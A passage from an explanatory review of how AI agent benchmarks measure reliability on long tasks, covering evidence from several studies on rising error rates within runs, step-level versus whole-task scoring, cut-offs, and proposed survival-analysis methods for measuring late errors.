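Zhao's estimates mostly pointed to rising hazards. In the older of METR's two public data releases, the 95% intervals for all five leading models excluded a constant or falling hazard. The same was true for nine of the ten leading models in the newer release. When Zhao used only the tasks in that release whose human times METR had measured, it was true for none of them. No model showed a clearly falling hazard in the main analyses.

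These results assume that the opening steps of long tasks are no harder than those of short tasks, which METR's data cannot confirm. If those steps are harder in long tasks, agents would fail more often on them from the start, and Zhao's method would wrongly show this as a hazard that rises within each task. The data therefore fit both agents that become less reliable during a task and agents that find long tasks harder throughout.

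### Measuring the change within a run

Zhao's chains of calculations provide a more direct test, because a program can check every step. If the risk of error at each step is constant within each problem, a 48-step run should succeed as often as two runs of the same problem both get through their first 24 steps. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the 48-step success rate was 49.5 percentage points below the rate expected under constant risk.

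Because this comparison uses pairs of runs on the same problem, survivor selection can't explain the shortfall. On at least some problems, runs were more likely to fail in the second half than in the first. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern over 96 steps, with a smaller gap of 13.2 points.

A developer who tested only the first 24 steps would have greatly overestimated how reliably Qwen3-8B completes a 48-step task. The model got every step right in 87% of runs when the task ended at step 24. If it had done equally well on the next 24 steps, it would have got all 48 right in about 76% of runs (0.87 squared). Zhao's figures imply that the true rate was at most 22%.

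Part of that error comes from the early steps, which Qwen3-8B got right less often when they were part of the longer task. The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b. Lengthening a task from 48 to 96 steps lowered the share of runs that got the first 48 steps right by 31.5 percentage points. To predict performance on a long task from its early steps, a developer therefore has to give the agent the whole task and score the early part, instead of setting a shorter task.

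This is good evidence that early tests can overstate reliability, but it comes from two open models and one type of calculation. Zhao did not test tool-using agents, which might be able to check a doubtful result before continuing.

### Longer versions of agent tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark with tasks closer to ordinary agent work. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, with more than 3,100 trajectories in total. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by combining several tasks into one.

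The researchers measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. A short task therefore still counts as short even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps repeating a failed click.

GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on longer versions of the tasks in all four areas. Success generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating system and database tasks. On simulated robot tasks, even a small extension made performance much worse.

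If an agent had the same 80% chance of completing each part of a task, its success rate would be 80% with one part, 64% with two, 51% with three and 41% with four, so the largest drop would come first. A success rate that stays level and then drops sharply suggests that the parts added later carry more risk. A developer who tested only the short versions would miss that added risk.

Even so, HORIZON doesn't establish that the error rate rises within a run. Its main charts plot success against the number of parts in a task, not errors against the step at which they occur. Adding a part may require more actions at one length than at another, and combining tasks gives the agent extra work, such as checking that it hasn't knocked over blocks it stacked earlier. The longer versions may therefore be harder from the first step, as in Zhao's experiments.

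Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the failures. They conclude that planning errors and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The labels seem fairly reliable, since they agreed well with a human's labels on 40 failed runs. But the results come from only two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so they can't show how much a stronger model would help.

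### Web tests that score one step at a time

In some tests, an agent never reaches a late state through its own actions. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks on real websites, uses recordings of people clicking, typing and choosing from menus. At each step, the model is given the page the person had reached and must predict the person's next action. If it predicts wrongly, it still gets the page the person reached next.

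In the original results, the best fine-tuned model got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks, but got every step right in only 5.2% of those tasks. Much better models exist now, but the gap between step and whole-task scores is still relevant to any test of this kind.

If the model had the same independent 52% chance of getting each step right, it would complete a task of average length, about seven actions, about 1% of the time (0.52^7). The actual rate was five times higher, probably because some tasks were shorter or easier than average, so correct steps clustered together. The step score therefore greatly overstates how often the model finishes a task, while raising that score to the seventh power understates it.

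These tests sample steps from throughout each recording, so they don't favour early ones. But like open-loop tests of driving systems, they can't measure whether an agent would recover from a mistake, such as opening the wrong page, and they can penalise a sensible action that the person in the recording didn't take.

### Cut-offs and small time budgets

Many tests stop an agent after a fixed number of steps. If the test counts unfinished runs as failures, a short cut-off lowers the score. For example, Singh and colleagues gave terminal agents 32 turns per attempt, so an agent that needed 40 turns would fail. A cut-off overstates reliability only if the test gives credit for reaching it without an error.

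Survival analysis treats a run that ends without an error as "censored", meaning that the event of interest had not happened when observation stopped. A run with no error in 20 steps is evidence only about those 20 steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents that could end an episode by making a claim. It treats agents that made no claim by step 20 as censored and estimates the chance of a first claim at each step. The study measures when agents end the episode rather than when they make mistakes, but researchers could analyse errors in the same way.

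Short tests can also overstate how well agents would do at research tasks with more time, because an agent can make quick progress and then stop improving. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research problems. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

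Those results don't show that agents made more errors late in a run. The 32 hours could cover several separate attempts, with only the best one counting, rather than a single long episode. The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did, but an agent that stops finding improvements may still make few outright mistakes.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides newer evidence from longer runs. It has eight AI research problems, each with a budget of 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Every participant uses the same coding agent. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

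Jaffe and Sherburn compare an expert's run with a model's by taking the lower of the two final scores and dividing the computing time the expert needed to reach it by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the result is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So by late 2026 the best agents could outperform experts on a budget much longer than two hours, though on different problems from those in RE-Bench.

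Newer models also made more use of the later hours. After the first 30 hours of computing, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often improved little on their first solution and mostly adjusted its settings. Some slowdown is natural, because a good solution is harder to improve than a poor one. Comparing the models with people starting from the same score at the same stage would show how much of the slowdown is due to the model.

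Speed and final quality are also improving at different rates. The leading models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. A test that allows little computing time mainly measures speed, so it could exaggerate how quickly final results are improving. The two rates are compatible if each further improvement requires much more computing than the last.

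TasteVal's clear feedback may make long runs easier than they would be in practice. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four problems without giving the model scores or explaining how they would calculate them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had scores available, so the comparison probably understates how the model would do against people who also worked without them.

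### Tests that can measure late reliability

A good test would have the agent continue from the results of its own actions until the episode ends. Researchers would record the first error in each run and how many runs reached each step. If possible, they would keep scoring later steps from the state the agent had reached, as Sinha and colleagues did. Giving late stages more weight, as ARC-AGI-3 does, lowers the score of an agent that fails late, but researchers would still need a record of where the errors happened.

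The analysis in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* offers a way to use such a record. If h is the error rate at step t, researchers can fit

ln(h/(1 − h)) = a_t + other effects

where a_t can take a different value at every step, so the curve is free to rise, fall or do both. The other effects might include the model and whether the agent kept its full history. They should also include the difficulty of each individual task, or survivor selection could still make the error rate appear to fall.

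Running whole episodes gives little information about the last steps when most runs fail earlier. In the opening example, where the error rate rises to 3%, only about 15 of 100 runs would reach step 81 without an error, and about seven of those would fail in the last 20 steps. If researchers instead started 100 runs at step 81 from a correct state, they could expect about 46 failures and estimate the late error rate much more precisely.

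If the starting states all come from successful runs, hard tasks will be missing, so researchers should use the same tasks for early and late starts. A correct starting state also removes the damage that the agent's own mistakes would have done. Starting other runs from the agent's actual state, with and without its earlier history, would help separate the effects of a damaged state from those of a long or misleading context.

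Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The error rate returned to about that of a separate 24-step task, so the later calculations were no harder in themselves. But the new task had shorter lists of numbers and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Using this method in practice requires a way to verify the intermediate result.

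Repeated trials are necessary because a single run can't show whether an agent always solves a task or solves it only half the time. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all attempts. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time, but if it has an even chance on every task, that falls to 25%.

Zhao argues that benchmarks with repeated runs could add fixed checkpoints, and comparable openings for short and long tasks, at little extra cost. METR, for example, already runs each task six times. The same problem doesn't have to appear at both lengths. When Zhao used half the problems at one length and the rest at the other, the difference between lengths was still detectable in all 200 random splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another.

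It is easy to make short and long versions of a task start the same way when the task is a chain of calculations, but harder in real work. HORIZON inserts steps between existing ones, which can change a task's opening. A software test could instead add requirements at the end, after a checkpoint that both versions share. The agent would see those requirements from the start in some runs and only at the checkpoint in others. Comparing these runs would show whether knowing that more work lies ahead makes the agent less reliable on the part it can already do.
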